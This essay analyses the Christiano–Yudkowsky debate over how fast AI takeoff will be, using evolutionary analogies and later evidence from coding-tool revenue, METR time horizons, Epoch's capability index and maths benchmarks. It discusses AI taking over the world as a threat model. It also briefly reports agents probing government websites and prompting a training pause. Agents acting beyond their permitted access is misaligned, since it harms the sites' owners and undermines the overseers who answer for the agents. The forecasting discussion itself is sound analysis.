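Christiano said the story then implies that AGI(n) takes over the world and perhaps makes some better robots on the way. In this story, making better robots is only slightly easier than taking over the world, so AGI(n−1) could not already have been doing it unless the versions were very close together. In that case, deploying AGI(n−1) would be pointless because AGI(n) would be about to arrive.

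Yudkowsky said that on a strict analogy, AGI(n) would become able to make more profitable robots one hour before it became able to take over the world. He said this was not his median forecast but was what happened historically. He did not explain why he chose one hour. The same doubtful proportional scaling that turns the last 10,000 years into forty days would turn a century into about ten hours, so a short time fits his other figures.

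The history behind this example is even more extreme than he said. People had farmed much of the planet's best land and had bred or killed most of its large animals before the first railway engine outran a cheetah in the nineteenth century. Speed, the measure Cheetahs Inc. cares about, would have given its owner no warning before a slow species took over the land his cheetahs ran on.

### The job with no counterpart

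The two men agreed on the mapping up to this point. Christiano then asked what he thought was the important question, which was when an AI becomes useful for replacing the people who design robots. Is that one hour before the AI that takes over, two years before, or something else?

Yudkowsky distinguished an AI that replaces the designers from one that simply runs as a better robot, and asked whether they could discuss running. Christiano said the two were totally different. He argued that the cheetah example is about running as a better robot, and that evolution has no equivalent to replacing the designers, even though that is "where all of the action and disagreement is". He said he did not care when humans became better cheetahs.

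Some of this follows from how evolution works. Natural selection shaped both cheetahs and hominids, so a hominid who was halfway to being an engineer could not help design either and gained nothing from that kind of work. But an AI system that is halfway to being an engineer can work for the company that trains it, by writing code or checking experiments.

Partial ability is also useful in this kind of work, whereas a sprinter even nine-tenths as fast as a cheetah loses every race against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory spends 10 billion dollars a year on research, and AI can do a tenth of its tasks almost instantly and for almost no money. If the staff move to the other tasks, the work takes nine-tenths as long, so research goes about 11 per cent faster, which is worth roughly a billion dollars a year. If AI does half the tasks, research goes twice as fast, and if it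 does nine-tenths, ten times as fast.

The calculation assumes that AI does each task properly and that people can hand over separate pieces of the work. If finding an assistant's errors takes more time than the assistant saves, then research also has a threshold below which AI doesn't help. The calculation also treats replacing people as gradual. Yudkowsky seems to have understood this differently, since he said that AI replacing humans at designing better robots sounded to him as if "the world is about to end or has already ended". That might well be true of an AI that did all of the design work, but Christiano was asking about a longer period in which AI did more and more of it.

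Yudkowsky did offer an evolutionary counterpart to automated research. He said that after humans run as better cheetahs, they take over the job of making the thing that makes better cheetahs, which he identified with humans starting to build AGI. From the viewpoint of Cheetahs Inc., the world then ends almost instantly. On this reading, the event most like automated research comes last. But he was describing humans building other minds, whereas AI that helps to make better AI is improving its own successor. No hominid ever redesigned its own brain, and the closest they came was improving their methods of thinking by learning and teaching.

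In the comments below Christiano and Yudkowsky, Gwern brought up a better counterpart, the horse, although he did not present it as one. He was puzzled by Christiano's remark that nobody invests in better cheetahs, because people have spent fortunes on faster horses for thousands of years. Armies needed speed for charges and chariots, and aristocrats wanted it for racing. Quarter horses, which are raced over short distances, now reach about 55 miles an hour, against roughly 60 for a cheetah. Gwern thought people had long been bad at breeding, and that horses had become easily a quarter faster just since the mid-nineteenth century, by which time racing was well established.

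So people had partly replaced natural selection in shaping runners, by breeding horses, long before they could build a machine that beat a cheetah. Christiano expects this order, with help in design coming before beating the specialists. Another commenter replied that horse breeding came only at the very end of the evolutionary story and was not what Christiano had been talking about. Christiano called the horses mostly a distraction and said he had been trying to distinguish natural selection from investors.

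Gwern drew a different lesson, which favours Yudkowsky. He argued that someone who invested in horses a century ago, expecting steady gains from breeding, would have lost heavily as cars and aircraft took over. Christiano agreed that a newer method often improves faster and overtakes the old one. But he thought that it usually starts out worse, and that in important fields people see it coming and invest heavily well before it takes the lead, as they did with early cars. On this view, someone following transport as a whole would not have been surprised, even though the horse investor was wrong.

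### Two branches of the technology tree

Yudkowsky found it hard to see why Christiano did not care when AI became a profitable robot, since profitable robots would surely attract the investment that Christiano needs for close competition between developers. Christiano agreed that they would be enough to attract it, and he expected AI to be an incredibly profitable robot. But he was more confident that AI would already be receiving huge investment as a way of automating research while it was still well short of taking over the world. He expected this investment to start years before the end.

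Yudkowsky replied that AI development has more than one branch. Factory robots were already important and counted as AI, but he placed them on the cheetah branch and systems such as MuZero on the hominid branch. Money spent on better factory robots does not directly improve MuZero, though it might pay for chips that MuZero also uses. Large sums could therefore go into AI without reaching the more important hominid branch.

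Christiano thought this was a mistaken view of AI, but said that accepting it would not change his conclusion. He argued that even if general AI is a separate line of development, it will be mediocre before it is great, and the mediocre version will be spectacularly valuable for speeding up research, especially research on general AI. To sympathise with Yudkowsky, he would also have to believe that general AI was very close to explosive self-improvement, or that the field would still be inefficient when general AI got close to that point.

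His argument avoids the cheetah problem because the first customer for an AI that does AI research is its own developer. A system that helps its laboratory build the next one sooner is worth money even if it can't beat a specialised robot in a factory. The laboratory can also keep this benefit private, which makes it less visible to the outside investors that Christiano expects to rush in.

### Human brains in elephant bodies

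Yudkowsky tried to put Christiano's view into evolutionary terms. If usefulness comes gradually, humans should have been great at various things, and so very profitable, long before they developed agriculture. But he said they were uncompetitive at most of what animals do. Christiano replied that human brains are great at basically everything, including controlling a body, which humans do far better than other animals.

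Yudkowsky pointed out that this is true if we have weapons, and that it is unwise to wrestle a chimpanzee or attack an elephant without them. Christiano said that brains are not why elephants win. He proposed an experiment to separate brain from body, in which a human brain, adapted to the task, operates a large animal's body. He expected the human to beat the real animal straightforwardly without tools. Yudkowsky called this a strange viewpoint and asked about a human in an elephant's body. Christiano thought elephants were one of the closest contests and questioned whether they were the best example. He still expected the human to win after a brief period of evolution to sort out the problems, and then decided that practice alone would probably be enough. Yudkowsky wondered whether Christiano's whole position depended on this high opinion of human brains.

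Christiano thinks that a brain able to do research is similar to one able to run a good factory robot, although the motors and limbs are different. If so, an AI that is getting better at research is also getting better at running robots, and its makers can sell it for either use. Humans would then be slow because of their legs rather than their brains. Robot-makers can put the same controller into different machines, whereas hominids had to use the body they inherited. But if controlling a body and doing science need different things from a brain, Yudkowsky's delay is real, and a system could be close to doing science while still controlling robots poorly.

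Christiano said he knew little about the biology and was slightly scared of asking zoologists, because he had found that people who study birds often insist humans are not special. He predicted that reasonable experts would rate human brains much better than other animals' brains for dexterity, movement and similar skills, and would say the comparison with big cats is not close.

Comparative research has tested part of this, mostly in primates and mostly by studying hand use. Heldstab, Kosonen and colleagues (2016), in *Manipulation complexity in primates coevolved with brain size and terrestriality*, watched 36 other primate species handling food in zoos and people eating in a university cafeteria. They sorted the actions into eight categories, according to whether the animal used one hand or two, moved its fingers together or separately, and handled one object or two. Species that could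 do the harder actions could usually do the easier ones, so the categories form a scale of difficulty. Species with bigger brains for their body size scored higher on this scale, and so did species that do well on cognitive tests.

Humans had by far the highest average score, 5.40, compared with the 4.98 that the trend in the other species predicted for a brain of our size. Large brains therefore go with both skilled hands and good test results, as Christiano would expect. Heldstab and colleagues suggest that other factors, such as walking on two legs, may have helped raise our score above the trend.

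The pattern doesn't hold everywhere, however. The same paper cites an earlier study that found no link between brain size and forelimb skill during feeding in carnivores, the group that includes cheetahs. That study doesn't show whether a big cat controls its body worse than a human would.

Fossil hand bones can extend the comparison to extinct hominids. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand*, compared 95 living and fossil primate species and found that those with longer thumbs relative to their fingers had larger brains. A long thumb makes it easier to grip small objects precisely. Almost all the hominids in the sample had unusually long thumbs for a primate, but about as long as the trend predicts for their brain size. The relationship is just as strong in species that nobody has seen using tools.

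The link was with the neocortex, not the cerebellum. The neocortex also supports planning and reasoning, which helps Christiano's argument, since it depends on the two kinds of skill sharing much of the brain. But the neocortex has separate areas for different jobs, and Baker and colleagues suspect the link comes from the areas that control movement and guide it by touch and sight. These could grow alongside the areas used for reasoning without one kind of ability turning into the other.

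Elephants, which neither study included, also pose a problem for Christiano's thought experiment. The huge number of neurons in an elephant's cerebellum probably play a large part in controlling the trunk. A human brain in an elephant's skull would have to manage without them or evolve them again, which might take much longer than Christiano's brief period. The evidence so far favours him on hands, but leaves open whether a human brain would be as good at operating other bodies.

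### One species and many firms

Before introducing G, Yudkowsky had asked whether the human case looked, on its surface, much more like his forecast than Christiano's, since one "corporation" won the whole race with zero competitors. Christiano agreed that it was more like Yudkowsky's forecast in how much the winner took, but he preferred "competitors who were tens of millions of years behind" to "zero competitors". He said that gap was reasonable for evolution but very long for AI.

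If his figure means how long other species would need to catch up, it fits crows or elephants but not the large-brained Neanderthals, who died out after meeting and interbreeding with our species. Our nearest rival was therefore close behind us when it lost, which makes the outcome look even more like Yudkowsky's scenario.

A lead shuts out competitors only if it is longer than the time the leader needs to become overwhelming. Humans went from the first farms to nuclear weapons in about 11,000 years, which was far too little time for chimpanzees to respond. An AI company with a six-month lead gets the same result only if its system goes from useful to overwhelming in under six months. Whether one company wins therefore depends on how fast takeoff is, so it would be circular to assume a single winner as evidence that takeoff will be fast.

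Christiano also found the comparison unpersuasive because people, unlike species, can pool their resources. They can raise huge sums and hire many staff for similar projects, and he thought that large coalitions systematically beat small ones. Even if research were impossible to share out, any serious competitor would still need a great many computers. He guessed that a year of progress in software was worth about a doubling of hardware. A firm with four times the computers could then match a rival with a two-year lead in software, and a small team with a hundredth of its rival's hardware would need a lead of about six and a half years. He allowed that if research can't be shared out and some teams are much better than others, the people who write the software could take a large part of the money and influence from whoever owns the machines.

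Yudkowsky doubted that large firms' success had anything to do with innovation. He thought today's concentration of power was fairly recent and owed a lot to regulation. In the 1980s and 1990s, as he remembered it, small startups were often better than Microsoft, which tried to crush them by means other than better technology. As he understood it, Christiano's model implied that small teams should never have beaten big corporations, so he thought those decades refuted it.

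Christiano had claimed only that large coalitions do so systematically, and he declined to pursue the point, saying he would prefer to make predictions. A reader argued in the comments that judging whether small firms have an advantage requires counting the startups that fail. If startups as a group earned 100 per cent while the rest of the economy earned 5, that would refute Christiano's picture, but 10 per cent would look like ordinary pay for taking risks. The reader also noted that a handful of people can make a hit video game, whereas a company making self-driving cars has to raise billions first. The reader asked which of these the first transformative AI would resemble, and was fairly sympathetic to the video game comparison. Evolution can't settle this question, because nothing in it corresponds to raising money.

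### What each man conceded

Yudkowsky granted that evolution was blind and agreed with Christiano that a gap of millions of years belonged to the old game. The next day he restated for Karnofsky his view that a central component of general intelligence starts working once enough pieces come together, and that it then takes "a big pile of that thing to do big things". He pictured somebody adding a gear, after which things begin to happen. Progress would perhaps be slow at first by his standards, with people still pushing the system along, and would then start to build on itself quickly.

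That early stage, when people are still pushing AI forward, is the one Christiano cares about. If it lasts for years, AI helps with research for years before the end, and the two forecasts differ less than the cheetah example suggests. Yudkowsky did not say how long it would last.

Christiano granted how completely one species had won. The argument about brains and bodies was testing whether general AI is like other machine learning, and he said that if he turned out to be wrong about that, the world would clearly be more like the one Yudkowsky described, though this alone would not persuade him that takeoff will be fast. On the question of when AI will begin to replace the people who design things, he was still "game to use evolution as an analogy to help answer that question", and he agreed it was informative.

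## Whether AI systems have become useful smoothly

Christiano expects AI to start helping with design years before it becomes overwhelming. If he is right, some of those years may already have passed. His reply to the argument from evolution depends on usefulness rising smoothly when developers select for it. In 2021 few people paid for the kind of system he had in mind, so he and Yudkowsky could only argue about what would happen. Their most concrete example was OpenAI's code-writing system Codex, released a month before their first conversation.

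### What they expected of Codex

Yudkowsky thought Codex had appeared suddenly, at a surprisingly high level. He doubted that any coding assistant already on sale could have written a simple asteroids game, even in a rigged demonstration. Christiano agreed that the Codex demonstration was radically better than earlier ones, but said Codex was still not useful. He thought a system improves steadily with each doubling in size or year of research, so whether there is a jump depends mostly on when developers build the first version. If they build it before it is good enough to matter much, its importance grows gradually, which he thought was what usually happened.

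Christiano's rough estimate was that revenue would climb quickly to some starting point below $10 million a year and then double every year. He also expected AI to move slowly from the level of weak human performers to that of the best on many tasks. Yudkowsky replied that he would have no right to feel very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He said he might be talked into a bet in which Christiano named a path and he took "literally anything else but that".

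They both saw problems with measuring progress by revenue. Programmers take time to adopt a tool, so revenue could rise smoothly even if the tool's ability jumped. Competition could also keep sellers' revenue far below the value of what they sell.

### What the tools earned

Microsoft began selling GitHub Copilot, which it built on Codex, in June 2022. In January 2024 it told investors that Copilot had more than 1.3 million paying subscribers. At the lowest price, about $100 a year, those subscribers would bring in about $130 million a year. Christiano's path, starting at $10 million in 2022, would have reached $40 million by then.

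The gap widened after that. Anthropic said that its coding tool Claude Code was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by November 2025, six months after its general release, and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. The makers of the code editor Cursor also reported passing $1 billion a year in November. Doubling every year from $10 million in 2022 gives only $160 million in 2026, and Claude Code alone was earning more than fifteen times that. Going from $10 million to $2.5 billion takes about eight doublings, or one every five to six months.

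Christiano was right that coding tools would start small and earn more as they improved, but he badly underestimated how fast this would happen. Yudkowsky had said that if he were betting on a big jump in income, he would pick a lightly regulated industry such as coding, which would have been a good choice. Income from individual products jumped, most of all from Claude Code, but the market as a whole grew more smoothly because customers were already paying for earlier tools.

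Whole companies have grown in a similar way. Sherwood News, citing OpenAI's chief financial officer, reported that the company's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion six weeks later. The last two figures are hard to reconcile, so at least one may be wrong or count something different. Anthropic announced annualized revenue of $14 billion in February 2026, and Reuters, citing one source, reported over $65 billion by the end of July. Smooth growth this steep can surprise even the company selling the product. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had planned for tenfold growth a year and saw an annualized rate of about eightyfold in the first quarter.

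Investment supports Christiano more clearly. In 2021 he estimated that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he was betting on trillions. Yudkowsky said that if spending on a single project to build general AI passed $50 billion, outside observers should take it as weak evidence that the world looked like Christiano's. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres. That total covers more than one project, and the data centres also serve ordinary customers, but it is much closer to Christiano's figures than to Yudkowsky's.

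The wider economy has changed much less. The International Monetary Fund put world growth in 2025 at a little over 3 per cent, which is an ordinary rate, and Yudkowsky expects growth to stay ordinary until the end. McKinsey, in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40 per cent of large firms were using AI agents at scale, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

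The revenue figures also bear on Yudkowsky's suggestion that a chimpanzee-level AI might earn little. He rated GPT-3 below a chimpanzee, yet Codex, which OpenAI built from GPT-3, started a business worth billions. This counts against his suggestion if we treat GPT-3 and its successors as stages on the path from chimpanzee to human. Yudkowsky can answer that these systems earn money from shallow skills, which he had always accepted was possible, and that his chimpanzee comparison was about systems closer to the core of generality.

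### How long a task AI can do

When Christiano proposed measuring the speed of AI progress, Yudkowsky questioned what could go on the vertical axis of the graph. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, later proposed an answer. It times skilled people doing a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI systems, and estimates the length of task that each system can complete with a 50% success rate.

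*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that on this measure GPT-4, released in March 2023, managed tasks that take a person about three and a half minutes. GPT-5 managed 214 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about twelve hours in February 2026. The task length has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to a fifth. Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

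The graph has no obvious break, but it has become steeper. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months after GPT-4, it would have been under two hours by February 2026, not twelve. The steepening is consistent with both men's views, since Christiano's allows growth to accelerate and Yudkowsky's does not rule out a smooth curve before the threshold.

METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at sixteen hours or more, and it says that values above sixteen hours are unreliable with its present tasks. A system able to do a month's work would look much the same on this scale as one able to do three days' work. If a threshold lies in that range, METR's graph will not show it. Longer tasks are slow and expensive to produce because somebody has to time people doing them.

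### The step in 2024

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index by estimating how hard each test is and how able each system is. It set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so the size of a point is arbitrary. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it reports that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. A September 2026 estimate puts the rate at 14 points a year.

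The record is less even than those averages suggest.

| Date | System | Index | Points a year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 3 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 25 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | 11 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 16 |

At the usual rate, the record would have risen by about 7 points between June and December 2024. It rose by 12.7 as OpenAI's o1, the first well-known reasoning model, arrived. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Its developers train it on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and reward it when it reaches the right answer. OpenAI had released a preview version in September, so the rise probably came in two stages.

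The extra 5.7 points equal about five months of progress at the newer rate. At the older rate of about 8 points a year, the record should have risen by only 4 points, so the extra is larger and equals just over a year of progress. Both figures are far below the ten years of progress that AI Impacts required before it called an advance a discontinuity.

If o1 had been a one-off jump and progress had returned to 8 points a year after December 2024, the record would have been about 157 by September 2026. If the steeper rate had applied from June 2024 with no jump, it would have been 161 to 163. The actual record is 167, so progress is best described as a steeper slope plus a small jump, though the size of the jump depends on starting from June 2024, after a slow year.

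Individual tests show a larger break. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems on the AIME, an exam used in choosing the American mathematics olympiad team, while o1 solved 74 per cent with one attempt per problem. In 2021 Shulman had told Yudkowsky that huge kinks in the graphs for automated programming or for the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, would convince him that they were living in Yudkowsky's world, if the kinks came from a local discovery much bigger than the transformer and not from larger inputs. The AIME result looks like such a kink, but o1 also uses far more computing power on each question, so larger inputs explain part of the gain. The index as a whole also moved much less.

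The reasoning models also bear on a narrower disagreement about what systems like GPT-3 needed to reach human level. Christiano expected that more layers, and perhaps a different training objective, would be enough. He thought the existing objective, predicting text, was too noisy. Yudkowsky expected these systems to need a big change of architecture first. The reasoning models kept the transformer and changed what training rewards, which is close to Christiano's guess. Yudkowsky could still say that learning to work through a problem is a big enough change to count as the one he expected.

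The step also fits Ngo's warning that usefulness can jump if it is only a by-product of what training rewards. Until 2024, the strongest language models had learned mainly to predict text, with some later tuning. Once training rewarded correct answers directly, problem-solving improved quickly. Developers had always wanted systems that could solve problems, but for years nobody had a training method that rewarded this skill well at large scale.

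### Tests that fell within months

Yudkowsky offered one general prediction as his own, that the time between an AI's first success at a narrow task and its passing the best humans would keep getting shorter, as it had from chess to Go. Christiano accepted the topic and suggested measuring how long AI takes to get from the level of a median high-school student to that of an olympiad medallist. He expected such progress to take years, not the decades that chess and Go had taken.

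Both forecasts have held up in mathematics. In 2021 the best language models solved about 7 per cent of MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, one point short of gold, and systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold in 2025.

Scores on harder tests have risen even faster. The top tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, Tier 4, consists of problems meant to challenge research mathematicians. The best score was about 5 per cent when Epoch published the tier in July 2025. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, had scored 97.6 per cent and that Epoch considered the tier saturated. The two scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch replaced the original 50 in June 2026 with a corrected set of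 43, after an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems.

A test score can rise quickly from bottom to top without any jump in ability. If ability grows steadily, the odds of solving a typical problem on a test of roughly uniform difficulty grow at a constant percentage rate. For the score to go from 5 to 97.6 per cent in fourteen months, the odds have to double about every six and a half weeks, which gives the following scores.

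| Months since July 2025 | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 3.5 | 22% |
| 7 | 59% |
| 10.5 | 88% |
| 14 | 97.6% |

AI gains two-thirds of the marks in the middle seven months, though its ability rises at the same rate throughout. Anyone who looked only at the first and last figures might conclude that AI had suddenly learned to do research mathematics. But the assumed rate is steady, and fast enough to take AI from poor to excellent in very little time.

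AI scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that people can solve all the games. When it released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September. Astra scored 99.9 per cent the same day with different surrounding software, which used methods OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the one comparable with earlier results. The higher score still shows that changing the software around a model can greatly improve its results, so a developer who discovered such a change late could produce a jump in performance from an existing system.

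ARC-AGI-3 is the best of these cases for Yudkowsky, because it tests whether a system can learn something unfamiliar, which he thinks shallow systems do badly. Over the same months, though, Epoch's index rose at close to its usual rate. An average over many tests can stay smooth while scores on single tests jump, much as Yudkowsky said of world output. Such an index would therefore reveal a dangerous ability only if that ability were spread across many tests.

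### Has AI doubled the speed of AI research?

Christiano offered a marker for takeoff that does not depend on benchmarks. At some point, he said, AI will make people and AI together twice as good at improving AI. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three months.

Yudkowsky asked whether the condition would be met if an old, narrow algorithm helped lay out chips, so that people could write a research paper in one month instead of two. Christiano said it would be met only if the whole field moved twice as fast. Yudkowsky then asked about journal editors, who might take as long as ever. Christiano meant total output, with all practical bottlenecks included. If some human gatekeeper always held the field back, the condition would never be met, and Christiano would have been wrong.

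In 2026, the laboratories published figures on how much of their work AI does. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written over 80 per cent of the code it merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security noted that more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

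These are large changes within a few months, but doing a quarter of the work does not necessarily make the field faster. Three outside economists, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, found that in ordinary software AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching increase in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. On those figures, 2.8 times the activity brings 1.3 times the output. If the same relationship held at higher levels, doubling output would take about fifteen times the activity. AI research may not behave like ordinary software, but it also has steps that writing more code does not speed up, such as long training runs.

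Epoch's index also gives no sign that the marker has been reached. If AI had doubled the speed of AI progress, and the index tracked that progress well, the record should now be rising by about 30 points a year. It rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. But each point may have become harder to gain, with AI's help only keeping the rate from falling.

Christiano thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people, for reasons unrelated to AI's ability, would not or could not use it to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing. In late September 2026, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training and other uses of its most capable models after its agents had probed government websites, and said it would resume training once it had more safeguards. A short pause at one company matters little. But if many laboratories held back their best systems for a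 long time while computing power kept growing, the end of the pause could bring a jump in usefulness that had nothing to do with the design of minds.

### Why so few results could count against Yudkowsky

Christiano complained in 2021 that Yudkowsky kept saying events would surprise people like Christiano, without saying which events. Yudkowsky could not say, partly because he thought the core of generality would arrive too late for anyone to collect on a bet, and that regulation would hide most of AI's economic effects before then. He also expected some trends to break upward but could not name them beforehand, and said that in 2015 he could not have picked Go as one of them.

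Cotra objected that Yudkowsky's view was narrower than it sounded. He was more confident than Christiano that powerful AI would come soon, so she thought he should disagree with trend-based forecasts somewhere before the end. Yudkowsky said he might like to buy insurance against upward breaks in a whole portfolio of trends, if Christiano would sell it cheaply. Christiano was willing to bet on any agreed count of such breaks. They did not settle on a bet, partly because each thought the other would fall back on the forecasts that a good professional forecaster would make anyway. Christiano said he could accept a disagreement that did not lead to different predictions, but that Yudkowsky should then stop claiming credit for his worldview's predictions.

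They did record one forecast on which they differed. In a February 2022 post, Christiano gave his probability that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 as 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky's as at least 16 per cent. The gold-level results of July 2025 therefore shifted the odds between their views by a factor of about two towards Yudkowsky's. A failure would have shifted them about 10 per cent towards Christiano's. Both thought gold unlikely, so the result is also evidence that each underestimated the pace of progress.

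Christiano's record on other questions is mixed. He gave Tesla a one-in-three chance of having full self-driving by 2024, which it did not achieve. He expected Nvidia, whose chips dominate AI, to lose its large markup and fall behind other companies exposed to AI, but Fortune reported that its quarterly revenue doubled within a year to $96 billion in mid-2026. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if GPT-4 followed the benchmark trends and yet seemed not much smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. Shulman expected people's impressions to keep following the benchmarks, and for GPT-4 they did.

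Yudkowsky can fit most of the last five years into his view. He had said that ten years on he would expect to see self-driving cars, a much better Codex and a large industry in AI companions, all built by gradient descent where developers could collect enormous amounts of data or let systems practise against themselves. Mathematics and code fit that description because a computer can check the answers. In his view, the core has not been reached, and the smooth revenue comes from shallow systems. But his view would have fitted five years of stagnation equally well, so it gains little support from smooth progress. Christiano said it should lose a little each time the boring outcome occurs.

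Christiano's own view has become easier to test. Asked what would not happen before the world economy had doubled within a four-year period, he listed automated researchers that could do the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human input. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. These agents are not yet the automated researchers he described, though the experiments of 2020 were often simpler. The world economy is also nowhere near doubling in four years. Christiano also said he would suspect he was in Yudkowsky's world if AI looked very smart but added little value. The revenue figures are evidence against that, but the flat share of firms reporting higher profits is some evidence for it.
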